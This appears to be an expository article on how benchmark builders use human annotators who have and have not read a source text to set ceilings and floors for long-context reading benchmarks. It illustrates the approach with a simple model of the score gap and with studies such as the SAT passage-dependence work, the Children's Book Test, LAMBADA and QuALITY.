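# Human baselines with and without task-relevant background in language-model benchmarks, and how to read the gap between them

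## Two groups of human annotators and what their scores are for

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare models with each other and sometimes with people. A few benchmarks that test how well models read long texts include two human scores, one from people who know the text behind the questions, such as a novel, and one from people who have never read it. Benchmark builders usually treat the higher score as the level a good model should reach, and the gap between the scores as evidence that the questions depend on the long text. The strength of that evidence depends on who the people were, what they could read while answering, and how many questions they saw. These details vary considerably between benchmarks.

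### What a benchmark score is

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability and that a research community has taken up as a shared way to compare methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, separates the phenomenon of interest from the task and metric that represent it. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For a benchmark about novels, the phenomenon might be understanding a whole book, and the task might be answering a list of questions about it. A model could do well at the task without understanding the whole book, and the two groups of people help to check for that.

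Multiple choice makes scoring easy. Bean and colleagues found it in 40.0% of the benchmarks they examined, and in 18.5% it was the only format. Each question has a gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer given matches that label. A person, or increasingly a model, chooses the gold label and can choose wrongly. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, had a language model write open-answer questions about 103 novels and filtered them by machine. They then checked a random 100 by hand and judged 95 fully correct. Even a reader who remembered the novels perfectly would presumably be marked wrong on some of the other five.

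Random guessing gives an expected score of one divided by the number of options, which is 25% for four options, 20% for five and 50% for a true-or-false question. A score of 55% is therefore far above chance with four options but barely above it with two. How blank answers are scored can also change a human score considerably. *BIOMRC* (2020), a dataset for reading comprehension on biomedical texts, describes an earlier study in which non-experts scored 68.01% because the scorers ignored blanks, which made up 21.11% of the questions. *BIOMRC* subtracts 21.11 from 68.01 to get a score of 46.90% with blanks counted as errors. But if 68.01% is the share of answered questions that were right, the corrected score is 68.01% of the remaining 78.89%, or about 54%.

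A model that gets 60% on questions with four options is well above chance, but the score alone doesn't show why it missed the other 40%. The model may be weak, or the questions may be ambiguous, badly labelled or too hard for anyone to answer. In *LongBench v2* (2024), a set of difficult questions on long documents, human experts got 63% right on one group of tasks and 79% on another, at a median of about eight minutes per question. In *NovelQA* (2024), people who had read the novels got 97%. A model's 60% is close to the 63% but far below the 97%. For this reason, Reuel and colleagues want benchmark papers to report both the chance level and human performance, and to state whether the people were average or expert. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues include a comparison with a human baseline.

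*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, calls for reports to state which humans answered, under which conditions, and how the evaluators kept those conditions comparable with the model's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. Such a sample may suit a test of general ability. But if the questions were about one particular novel, usually hardly anyone in the sample would have read it, and the score would mostly reflect that lack of familiarity.

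### One question, two annotators

In the two-group design, informed and uninformed human annotators answer the same benchmark questions. Informed annotators have read the source material or have the relevant expertise, while uninformed annotators lack that background. Both groups see the same snippet, a short piece of the source text that appears with the question.

In an invented example, the snippet comes from chapter 31 of a novel about a family shop. A supplier, Mr Vasey, has come for his money, and Ines, who has been standing idle at the window, pushes the cash box across the counter and tells him to count it out himself. The question is why she does this, and the options are that she is too busy to count, that she trusts him, that she wants him to see how little the shop has left, and that she cannot do the sum.

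The gold label is that she cannot do the sum. According to chapter 3, Ines never learned arithmetic and has hidden this from everyone since. That passage is long-range context, meaning information that the answer requires but that lies far from the snippet in the source. An informed annotator who remembers chapter 3 can answer easily. An uninformed annotator can see that Ines is idle and so not too busy, but the snippet fits the remaining options about equally well, and many people would probably choose trust.

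In a set of 100 questions built like this one, the snippet would rule out one of the four options in each. An uninformed annotator who guesses at random among the other three would get about 33 right, compared with 25 for blind guessing. An informed annotator who remembers the decisive passage for 78 questions and guesses among three options on the other 22 would get about 85. The gap, which is informed accuracy minus uninformed accuracy, would be about 52 percentage points.

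Builders use the informed score as the ceiling, the best score to expect on the task. It shows that people can do the task and how closely their answers match the gold labels. Without it, builders couldn't tell whether a benchmark that every model fails is hard or broken. But the ceiling isn't a strict upper limit. The informed annotators in the example scored 85 partly because they had forgotten a fair amount, and a model that can look up chapter 3 at any moment could score higher.

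The uninformed score serves as the floor: the score that one can reach without the source material. It can lie above chance, as 33 lies above 25, because snippets leak clues and because people know a lot about how shopkeepers and stories tend to behave. A model that scored 35% on the invented questions would beat blind guessing by ten points and would still have shown next to nothing about its reading of the book. (Reuel and colleagues appear to mean something else by floors and ceilings, namely the lowest and highest values of the metric itself. A benchmark can report those without testing a single person.)

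The same reasoning works for a model tested against itself. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares a model's scores with no evidence, with the full text and with only the relevant passages. Two systems may both score 0.60 with the text, but if one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the text was worth 0.50 to one system and only 0.10 to the other. Xia then divides the improvement that a model gets from the full text by the improvement it gets from the relevant passages alone:

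(score with full text − score with no evidence) / (score with relevant passages − score with no evidence)

Applying the same formula to the human floor (33%) and ceiling (85%) from the shop novel puts a model that scores 59% halfway between them. The fraction has no useful meaning when the relevant passages don't improve the score. Xia also warns that the score with those passages is a reference point, not a guaranteed maximum.

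### Three meanings of "background"

Papers describe their informed annotators as people with background, context or history, and these words cover rather different situations.

The annotator may have read the source earlier, perhaps years ago, and now answers from memory. The clearest example is *Personality Understanding of Fictional Characters during Book Reading* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which gave PersoNet, a dataset about the personalities of fictional characters, to people who had and had not read the books. In *NovelQA*, readers who already knew the books answered 100 questions on five novels. They scored 97 on multiple choice but 90 when they had to write the answers, so the format alone lowered this ceiling by seven points. In *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether invented back-stories fitted novels they knew well. Their accuracy was 82%, and many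 of the disagreements came from participants who were tired or had overlooked or forgotten something.

In other studies, background means being allowed to read more of the source or spend longer on it, and no annotator needs to have seen it before. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), or somewhat under 4,000 English words. Annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, while human performance without that pressure was 93.5%.

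Expertise is a different kind of background, since an expert knows the field but may never have seen the text. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compares experts with non-experts in this sense, and so does *BIOMRC*, where both groups could read the passage. The *BIOMRC* non-experts averaged 81.67% when the passage showed the names of the biomedical entities and 55.56% when it did not. Their agreement with each other was also low without the names (47.22%), and the paper suggests this may be because they then had to rely more on a text they had trouble understanding. A difference between experts and non-experts on such a test cannot come from long-range context, because everyone has the whole passage.

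Expertise and access to text can also substitute for each other. *Quasar* (2017), a pair of datasets for answering questions by search, found that non-experts who could search the background collection matched or beat experts. With novels, expertise is less likely to make up for not having read the text. A professor of literature who has never read the novel about the shop will probably miss why Ines pushes the cash box across the counter, which a twelve-year-old who finished the book last week would probably understand.

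### Why a long book does not guarantee a long-range question

Current models can take in whole novels at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepts 1.05 million. Asking questions about a whole novel is therefore an easy way to build a benchmark that looks demanding, but the length of the input is a poor guide to how much of it the answer requires. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and let models open parts of them, with only a small amount of text in view at a time. Across seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher this way than with the full input, and GPT-5.6 Sol always scored at least one point higher.

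This result shows that a model's success on a long input is poor evidence that it needed to read all of it. The questions may still have required long-range context, since a model can open chapter 31, then search the early chapters for Ines and find the passage about arithmetic, without ever having the whole book in context.

There is also some reason to expect that questions about long texts will, by default, have answers contained in a short passage. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. In documents of several thousand tokens, 75–80% of the cases required at most the last 96 tokens, roughly 70 words. The study counted only cases that the model got right with confidence, which probably favours easy ones, and predicting a word is not the same as answering a question. Still, anyone who writes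 questions by paging through a novel will tend to produce many that can be answered from a single page. *LooGLE* (2023) criticised existing benchmarks on these grounds, because their tasks mostly required a model to find one sentence or paragraph.

In the *PRELUDE* paper, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on about 100 multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench, which includes questions on novels, and about as many from DetectiveQA, which uses detective stories. The model answered them with no book, with the single most useful passage, and with twenty passages.

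| Benchmark | Chance level | No book | Best single passage | Twenty passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, multiple choice | 25% | 77% | 84% | 85% |
| DetectiveQA | 25% | 50.5% | 55.2% | 73.3% |

Adding nineteen more passages raised scores by one point on ∞Bench and by eighteen on DetectiveQA. The DetectiveQA result is much closer to what a long-context benchmark should show. The retrieval system searched with the correct answer as well as the question, so the single passage was about as helpful as one passage can be. The same comparison used a human ceiling of 100% for ∞Bench, but nobody had measured it. Yu and colleagues accepted the ∞Bench paper's statement that people do nearly perfectly. With that ceiling, GPT-4o without the book falls short by 23 of the 75 points between chance and the ceiling, or 31%. If real readers scored 90%, it would fall short by 13 of 65 points, or 20%.

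Benchmark builders have responded with filters. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) requires that models can solve a task when the text is short but not when it is missing. Du and colleagues gave four strong models their questions without the books and deleted every question that any model got right. This step accounts for most of the reduction from 11,584 questions to 1,124. *Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a filter that drops a question if the best-matching 360-word passage can support the answer. Other builders try to write questions that depend on distant parts of a book. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), every question requires information from at least two separate places in a book, and the median distance between the first and last is 49% of the book's length.

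Even with all of these checks, people who have not read the book are still useful. Withholding a famous novel from a model does not make the model uninformed, because it may have been trained on the novel or on many essays about it. A person can say whether they have read it. Nobody can tell from GPT-4o's 77% how much came from memory of the novels and how much from common sense and suggestive answer options. Scores from people who had never read those novels would have given at least a rough idea of how much common sense and the answer options contributed.

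## What a gap between the groups can show in principle

The share of questions that need the source can differ from the gap between informed and uninformed annotators. If the gap is 26 points, the share is often higher than 26%, because uninformed people guess some of those questions right and informed people forget part of what they have read. It can also be lower, for instance if the informed annotators are better readers. A simple mathematical model helps separate these effects.

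### A model of the gap

The model is only an illustration and does not come from the benchmark papers. It sorts multiple-choice questions by what people need in order to answer them. Anyone can answer a share L from the snippet. A share S is answerable only with the source. On the rest, neither helps, perhaps because the question is ambiguous or the gold label is wrong. Informed people recall what they need for a share m of the S questions. Whoever has no answer guesses at random and is right with probability c, the chance level. This gives:

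Uninformed accuracy = L + (1 − L)c

Informed accuracy = L + Sm + (1 − L − Sm)c

Gap = Sm(1 − c)

Suppose that L is 0.40, S is 0.35 and c is 0.25. Uninformed people know the answers to 40% of the questions and correctly guess a quarter of the other 60%, so they score 55%. Informed people with perfect memory know 75% and correctly guess a quarter of the remaining 25%, so they score 81.25%. The gap is 26.25 points, although 35% of the questions need the source. If informed people recall only 80% of what they need from the source (m = 0.8), their score falls to 76% and the gap to 21 points.

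One can also work backwards from the scores:

L = (uninformed accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

S = gap / (m(1 − c))

Scores of 55% and 76% give an L of 0.40. Calculating S also requires m. Using the true m of 0.8 gives an S of 0.35, while assuming perfect memory (m = 1) gives 0.28. Since m cannot exceed 1, dividing the gap by (1 − c) gives the lowest value of S that fits the scores, provided that the other assumptions hold.

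In PersoNet, a dataset about fictional characters, each question has five options. Yu and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.92% for people who had read the books and 42.50% for people who had not. Under the model, L is then about 0.28 and S is at least 0.32. As a rough check on S, the non-readers marked about 35% of the questions as unsolvable without the earlier story, and 37 of the 160 questions (23%) remained after the readers verified these cases. The estimate from the gap is therefore at least roughly right.

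The value of m is harder to estimate, and it probably varies with the type of question. *Very long‐term retention of a novel* (Stanhope, Cohen and Conway, 1993) tested 140 former students on Dickens's *Hard Times*, 3 to 39 months after they had studied it. Memory for the characters declined rapidly in the first few months, then levelled off. The students forgot names faster than roles, and remembered important events better than minor ones. *A novel study* (Doolen and Radvansky, 2021) followed memory for four novels over several years and found that people retain the events for a long time. A builder who asks about major events can therefore expect a fairly high m. Questions about details that a summary would leave out, which PRELUDE's criteria for long-context tasks favour, probably have a lower m, so they would produce a smaller gap even if all of them required knowledge of the book.

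### Guessing, films and better readers

The assumption about random guessing is the easiest to challenge. Wilcox, in *Bounds on the k out of n Reliability of a Test*, cites empirical studies suggesting that test takers frequently violate it. He proposes instead that people eliminate as many wrong options as they can and guess among the rest. Some people also hold false beliefs that lead them to eliminate the right answer.

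Partial knowledge can help or hurt on a multiple-choice question, depending on the wrong options. Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, gives the example of a student who is asked how many prime numbers are below 20 and wrongly counts 1 as prime, getting nine instead of eight. If 9 is among the options, the student picks it and is wrong. If the options are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the student can discard the absurd ones and arrive at 8. Han also notes an older finding that estimated guessing rates on real tests tend to be lower than one divided by the number of options, probably because weak test takers choose attractive wrong answers.

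If g is the rate at which people without the necessary knowledge get the S questions right, the gap becomes Sm(1 − g). If the wrong options are tempting enough to lower g from 0.25 to 0.10, then with perfect memory and S at 0.35, the gap grows to 31.5 points, and the original formula would give an S of 0.42.

In the invented novel about the shop, the error goes the other way, because each snippet rules out one of the four options and g is really one third. Someone who took g to be one quarter would conclude from the uninformed score of 33% that people can answer 11% of the questions from the snippet, when they can answer none. Builders can check for this problem by looking at how the wrong answers are distributed, since random guessing would spread them about evenly over the wrong options.

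Uninformed annotators may also know the story from a film. If they can answer a share f of the S questions from the film, the gap shrinks to S(m − f)(1 − c). With m at 0.8 and f at 0.3, it falls from 21 points to about 13. The questions they answer from the film would seem answerable from the snippet. Films can also mislead informed annotators. Yu and colleagues told PRELUDE annotators to judge by the novel alone and disregard adaptations, after trial annotation showed that they needed this rule.

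Differences in ability are probably the most awkward problem, because people who finish long novels may well be better readers than people who don't. If they can answer an extra 10% of the questions from the snippet alone, the gap grows by 7.5 points, even if no question needs the source. A sensible control is to give both groups snippets from a book that neither has read. If the informed group still scores higher, that difference cannot come from knowledge of the source.

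Educational researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades. *Absolute and Relative Measures of Instructional Sensitivity* (Naumann, Hartig and Hochweber, 2017) describes an index from 1966 that takes the share of students who answer a question correctly after instruction and subtracts the share who did so before. Without an untaught control group, this index cannot separate the effect of teaching from the effect of students growing older. The paper also describes a relative version, which subtracts the average improvement on the whole test from the improvement on the question. If one question goes from 40% to 60% correct while the average goes from 30% to 50%, the question's relative improvement is zero.

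Benchmark builders could do the same with the gap on each question. The subtraction would remove any advantage in ability that raised scores equally on every question, and the questions that depend most on the book would stand out. But it would also remove any dependence on the book that all the questions share, so it cannot show whether the benchmark as a whole depends on the book. Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *100-LongBench* that most long-context benchmarks lack a proper metric for separating performance on long texts from a model's baseline ability.

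### Different kinds of reading behind the same gap

Even if all the assumptions held, S would still include questions that make very different demands. A reader of the shop novel needs one passage from chapter 3 to explain why Ines pushes the cash box across the counter. A question about who ruined the business might require the reader to follow debts, quarrels and bad decisions through twenty chapters. Anyone with a general sense of Ines's pride could answer a third question, about whether she would accept a neighbour's help, without recalling any particular scene. Three benchmarks, each made entirely of one of these types, have the same gap if S and m are the same.

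PersoNet appears to mix questions that need background for different reasons. Yu and colleagues sorted the 37 questions that had survived verification by why people needed the earlier story. In 17, several traits fitted the snippet, and the character's past behaviour ruled out the wrong ones. A general impression of the character may have been enough to answer many of these. In another 11, the snippet made too little sense on its own to suggest any trait. Only the other 9 required the reader to reason from earlier events to the present scene, for example by analogy.

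Integration can even make the gap smaller, so a larger gap does not necessarily mean more integration. Suppose that an informed person remembers any given passage with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. Then m is 0.8 for questions that need one passage, but 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, for questions that need three. With S at 0.35 and four options, the gap falls from 21 points to about 13, although the questions now require more of the book. Independence is a crude assumption. *A novel study* (Parra and Radvansky, 2024) starts from the theory that people tend to remember or forget certain events as a whole. If the three passages belonged to one such event, m would fall less.

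### How hard evidence is to find and how much of it is needed

In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) define two useful terms for these differences. Scope is the minimum amount of information that a task requires, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find. Dispersion is higher when the wording obscures the information, when irrelevant text separates its parts, or when fewer places in the document contain it.

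Their examples use the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion. Counting the syllables in the article requires the whole text, so the scope is large, but there is nothing to search for. Saying whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires at least two snippets from different parts of the text, which raises the dispersion. Explaining what makes the city prominent on the world stage involves both large scope and high dispersion.

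Goldman and colleagues surveyed the benchmarks of the time and found that the great majority of tasks had small scope, and that those with the largest scope were artificial, such as extracting the most common words. They classified the tasks by their own judgement and deliberately gave no formula.

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) defines scope as the evidence's share of the text, and dispersion as the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If a document of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant passages of 100 tokens each, about 50,000 tokens apart, the scope is 0.2% and the dispersion is about 50%. The paper also defines reasoning depth as the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before.

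The LURCH benchmark has 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources. The median text is 103,000 tokens long, but evidence makes up a median of only 0.66% of the text. In a text of median length, that would be about 680 tokens, or perhaps a page and a half of a novel.

They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within each source, they compared questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each property while holding the others fixed. Expected scores fell by 2.14 points for scope, 1.60 for depth and 1.10 for dispersion, compared with 1.66 for text length. These effects are modest, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash a larger scope went with higher scores. But the difficulties add up. On 164 questions that were above the median on all three properties but extreme on none, the models scored 5.4 points below average.

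The formula leaves out part of what Goldman and colleagues mean by dispersion. The passage about Ines and arithmetic is a single block, so its measured dispersion is zero. But by their broader definition it is fairly hard to find, because it appears only once in the novel and nothing about a cash box would lead a newcomer to look for it in chapter 3.

### Conditions that separate retrieval from integration

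To learn which kind of reading a gap reflects, builders can give uninformed people more than the snippet but less than a full reading of the book. The table illustrates this with three invented benchmarks, each with L at 0.40, S at 0.35 and four options per question. In each benchmark, all the questions that need the source are of one type, and informed people with perfect memory score 81%. All the scores are made up to show the expected pattern.

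| What uninformed people get besides the snippet | One passage needed | General familiarity needed | Whole plot needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| The one most relevant passage | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| A summary of the book | 58% | 79% | 63% |
| A searchable book and ten minutes | 79% | 71% | 63% |
| The full text and time to read it | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If people reach the ceiling with one passage, the questions test retrieval, however long the book is. If they do well with the passage but not with a searchable copy of the book, the evidence is short but hard to find. A high score with the summary means that the main plot or a general picture of the characters is enough to answer the questions. The case that the questions require combining information from across the book is strongest when people score near the floor with all the shorter aids and reach the ceiling with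 the full text. If even the full text doesn't help, the questions or the gold labels are probably flawed.

A further condition that gives people all the relevant passages together would show whether they struggle to find the evidence or to combine it. Giving informed people the full text is also useful. If their scores rise when they can reopen the book, forgetting had lowered the original ceiling.

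All of these conditions are imperfect. Whoever selects the relevant passage usually knows the answer, and the annotator can infer from the selection what matters. A summary may happen to contain the decisive sentence. Reading the book affects any later answers, so a study needs either different annotators for each condition or a fixed order from less information to more. With a fixed order, annotators may stick to their earlier answers.

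Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) ran a small version of the one-passage test in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. They used HotpotQA, whose questions crowd workers had written to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Graduate students who saw both necessary paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones answered 200 questions and scored 87.37 on F1, a measure of the overlap between an answer and the gold label. A different group, who did not see one of the two necessary paragraphs, still scored 82.06. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain reserve was established to protect. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so readers can answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

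One can also vary the amount of text systematically instead of choosing the aids by hand. The LAMBADA paper did a simple version of this with people, comparing whole passages with final sentences alone. *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?* (Yang, 2024) did it with Gemini 1.5 Flash, showing the model stretches of different lengths from each text. It estimated the shortest stretch that is enough for an answer and how many places in the text contain such a stretch. A separate noise term accounts for lucky guesses and answers the model already knew.

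Among questions with right or wrong answers, the share that tested retrieval ranged from 0 to 67% across tasks, and the share that needed roughly the whole text ranged from 0 to 89%. In QuALITY, one sentence of the text is enough to explain why a character was "unconscious" during language lessons, while explaining why another character framed someone for theft takes about fifty sentences. But the results depend to some extent on the model. When Yang repeated the analysis with PaLM 2-S, the median rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.43 for length and 0.41 for the number of places.

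### Why a small gap is ambiguous

A small gap may mean that the benchmark doesn't require the book it is based on, or that the informed annotators retained too little of the book. Naumann and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in education, where unchanged answers after a course may mean that the teaching was ineffective or that the test was insensitive to it.

In the model, a gap of 5.25 points can arise because only 7% of the questions need the source and informed people remember everything, or because 35% need it and informed people remember a fifth of what they need. With L at 0.40 and four options, both cases produce scores of 55% and 60.25%, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. But if informed people could reopen the book, they would stay at about 60% in the first case and rise to about 81% in the second.

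The level of the scores sometimes helps explain the gap. If uninformed people know 80% of the relevant story from a film and informed people remember all of it, the gap is again 5.25 points, but the scores are 76% and 81.25%. High scores in both groups suggest that people can answer well without reading the source, either because the snippets are easy or because the story is famous. If both groups score low, that suggests forgetting, tempting wrong options or bad questions.

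A small gap can hide many questions that need the missing text, as the gap of about five points on HotpotQA shows. Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by hand and judged that 27 required both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy only because the irrelevant paragraphs contained no plausible rival answer, and 26 included more clues than necessary. If people without the second paragraph had guessed half of the 27% right, withholding it should have lowered their score by about 13 points. The actual gap may have been smaller because some of the students already knew the missing facts and because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. The small gap is therefore good evidence that most of the questions don't need both paragraphs, but concluding that almost none do would be wrong for roughly a quarter of them.

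## Experiments that limit what people may read

People who have read a novel differ from people who haven't in ways that benchmark builders can't control. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing a text that no participant has seen and randomly assigning how much of it each person reads. Random assignment spreads better readers about evenly across the groups, and with an unfamiliar text, no one has seen the film or had years to forget the plot. A gap between the groups then shows that the withheld text made the difference, which a comparison of existing readers can't establish on its own. The texts in such studies are usually short because the experimenter has to pay participants to read them.

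### Reading tests without the passage

The most severe restriction is to remove the whole text and leave only the questions. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) did this with college undergraduates in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, using reading questions from the American college entrance test. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would give 20%, and the students scored well above that. Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

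Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994. Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, where they gave more weight to the high correlation between scores with and without the passages than to students' ability to answer many questions without them. But a correlation shows little about how much the passages help. If every student scored exactly 40 points higher with the passages, the correlation would be perfect despite the 40-point gap. The correlation shows that the same students do well in both conditions, as one would expect if good readers are also good at drawing inferences from questions.

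After the SAT changed in 1994, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* compared scores with and without the passages on two parallel forms of the new test. Scores without the passages were again much better than chance, and the paper classified more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, investigated how students answer reading questions without seeing the passages. They gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the new test, then asked about their strategies. The students most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with the other questions, and working out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers in the set. These strategies were also more likely than the others to produce correct answers.

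Benchmarks that ask many questions about one book could have the same weakness. In the invented novel about the shop, a later question might ask who takes over the accounts after Ines admits that she cannot do arithmetic. An uninformed annotator who saw both questions would know from the later one why Ines pushed the cash box across the counter. Showing each annotator only one question per book would prevent this.

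Education Week (1994) reported that Powers and Wilson gave 350 high school juniors the new test's questions without the passages. The juniors beat chance but did worse than 10,000 students who had taken the test with its passages in trials in 1990 and 1991. Students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. If the 10,000 were more typical students than the verbally able 350, the difference between the groups understates how much the passages help.

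Test makers can also remove the answer options. In PAR's *GORT-5*, a version of the Gray Oral Reading Test, students read stories aloud and then answer open-ended questions. This format removes clues in the options and makes lucky guesses less likely. PAR says it ensures that the questions depend on the passage, but most people could answer some open-ended questions, such as why a boy took his umbrella, without reading the story.

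### The Children's Book Test

In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) measured how much a wider context helps people fill in a missing word. For each question in their Children's Book Test, they took 21 consecutive sentences from a children's book and removed one word from the last. The reader chooses from ten words, so chance accuracy is 10%. In the test set, the first twenty sentences together average about 445 words.

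Fifteen native English speakers answered a random 10% of the test questions. For each question, one person saw only the last sentence and a different person saw all 21 sentences.

| Type of missing word | Last sentence only | All 21 sentences | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 52.0% | 81.6% | 29.6 |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% | 17.2 |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% | 11.2 |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% | 3.2 |

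The study collected 2,000 answers, or about 250 for each score in the table. The gap for prepositions is therefore about eight answers and could easily be chance, but the gap for named entities is much too large for that. The average gap across the four types is about 15 points, which describes neither named entities nor prepositions well. Benchmarks about novels may hide similar differences if they report one gap for questions about motives, places and dates together.

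Under the simple model from the previous section, a gap of 29.6 points with ten options means that at least 33% of the named-entity questions need the earlier sentences. The true share is probably higher, because people can often narrow down the options. In one question, the last sentence is about a woman who thought that "Mr. ____" had exaggerated matters a little. Only two of the ten options, Baxter and Cropper, fit naturally after "Mr.", so someone who sees just this sentence has an even chance of being right. The earlier sentences show that the answer is Baxter, who has been warning her about Cropper. If people could narrow every question that needs the earlier sentences to two options, the share of such questions would be about 59%.

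The human gap also gives a standard for judging whether a model uses the context. Hill and colleagues tested an LSTM, a type of neural network then common in language modelling. On named entities, it scored 40.8% with only the last sentence and 41.8% with all 21 sentences, a gain of one point compared with thirty for people. The 41.8% score alone would have been weaker evidence that the LSTM made little use of the context, because a model can score below people for many reasons.

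On prepositions, the same network scored about 80% in both conditions, beating the 70.8% scored by people who had the full context. Hill and colleagues suggest that several prepositions sometimes fit, and that people choose a less frequent one than the book's author did. If so, 70.8% is a poor ceiling, because it partly measures how often readers choose the same preposition as the author.

### How LAMBADA selects its passages

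The Children's Book Test keeps questions whether or not they need the context. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) criticised this in *The LAMBADA dataset*, noting that people could often guess the word from the last sentence alone, and that in about a fifth of cases they failed even with the wider context. LAMBADA therefore contains only passages that passed a filter designed to remove both kinds of question.

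The passages come from unpublished novels, so that readers and models could not rely on knowing the books. Each has an average of 4.6 sentences of context followed by a target sentence, about 75 tokens in total. The task is to guess the last word of the target sentence, without answer options. Paperno and colleagues first discarded every passage for which any of four simple language models gave the right word a probability of at least 0.00175. They then showed a random sample of the remaining passages to crowd workers in three steps:

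1. One person read the whole passage and had one guess. If the guess was wrong, the passage was out.
2. A second person did the same. A pilot study had shown that the first step alone let through passages that an especially able or lucky person had guessed.
3. Up to ten other people saw only the target sentence and had three guesses each. If any of them found the word, the passage was out.

The first step removed 84–86% of the passages, the second another 6–7% and the third another 3–5%. At the midpoints of these ranges, 1,000 passages would shrink to 150, then 85, then 45. Paperno and colleagues report that about one in 25 passages survived. Workers read more than 200,000 passages at the first step to produce the final dataset of 10,022.

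The people who took part in the filtering got every surviving passage right with the full context and every one wrong without it. Their gap is 100 points only because Paperno and colleagues deleted every passage that would have made it smaller, so it can't be used to estimate how often fiction requires context or how well people score on the dataset. Measuring human accuracy with or without the full context requires people who took no part in the filtering.

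The filter is probably better at removing passages that people can guess from the target sentence alone than at removing passages that many people can't guess with the full context. If one person in five could find a passage's last word from the target sentence within three guesses, the passage would get past ten readers only about 11% of the time. If only half of all readers could guess the word with the full context, the passage would still pass the first two steps 25% of the time. LAMBADA may therefore contain a fair number of passages that many people would get wrong.

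The discard rates allow a rough estimate of this effect. Of the 150 passages that the first person guessed correctly, the second person guessed about 85, or 57%. A third person would probably do better on those 85, because the second step removed many passages that the first person had guessed by luck. If passage difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for varying proportions, the third person would get about 71% right. The third step probably lowers this figure, since it removes passages that are easy even without context. But careful readers might do much better than workers who received 22 cents for ten passages. A test with new readers would be more reliable than this calculation, but the LAMBADA paper does not report one. The calculation still shows that 100% would be a poor guess for the ceiling.

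The filter also changed what kind of reading the dataset tests. The reader now mostly has to choose the right word from a few recent sentences. More than 80% of the surviving passages contain the missing word in the context, compared with less than 15% of the passages that the workers started from. Of the missing words, 48% are proper nouns, 37% are common nouns, and only 7.7% are verbs. In a typical example, several people discuss a dead craftsman, and the reader has to work out that the next speaker is Gabriel, whose name has already appeared. The reader still has to follow the conversation, since picking a random capitalised word from the passage is right only 7.3% of the time.

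This bias probably arises because two readers must produce exactly the same word as the author. If a character walks away "confidently", a reader who understood the scene might write "calmly" and fail. The filter removes such passages even when the context matters a lot. Some passages that require harder inferences did survive. One describes toast, fruit and cold water, and the reader has to guess that the narrator misses coffee.

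### QuALITY's timed and untimed readers

The QuALITY benchmark limits reading time instead of text. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that a person could not answer by skimming or searching, so they had two groups answer each question. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 crowd workers who had passed a reading test.

In the timed procedure, five people answered each question. They could study the question and its four options for as long as they liked before opening the passage. They then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. A missing answer counted as wrong. The ten questions in each set came from different passages, which prevented the trick that Powers and Wilson's students had used.

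In the untimed procedure, three people (or five, for the development and test sets) read the passage carefully and answered all twenty questions written about it, which took them 50–60 minutes. They also marked questions as ambiguous or unanswerable and judged how much of the text each question required. Their votes and the writer's answer determined the gold labels. Pang and colleagues kept the 6,737 of 7,620 questions that had a clear majority answer and that most annotators found answerable and unambiguous.

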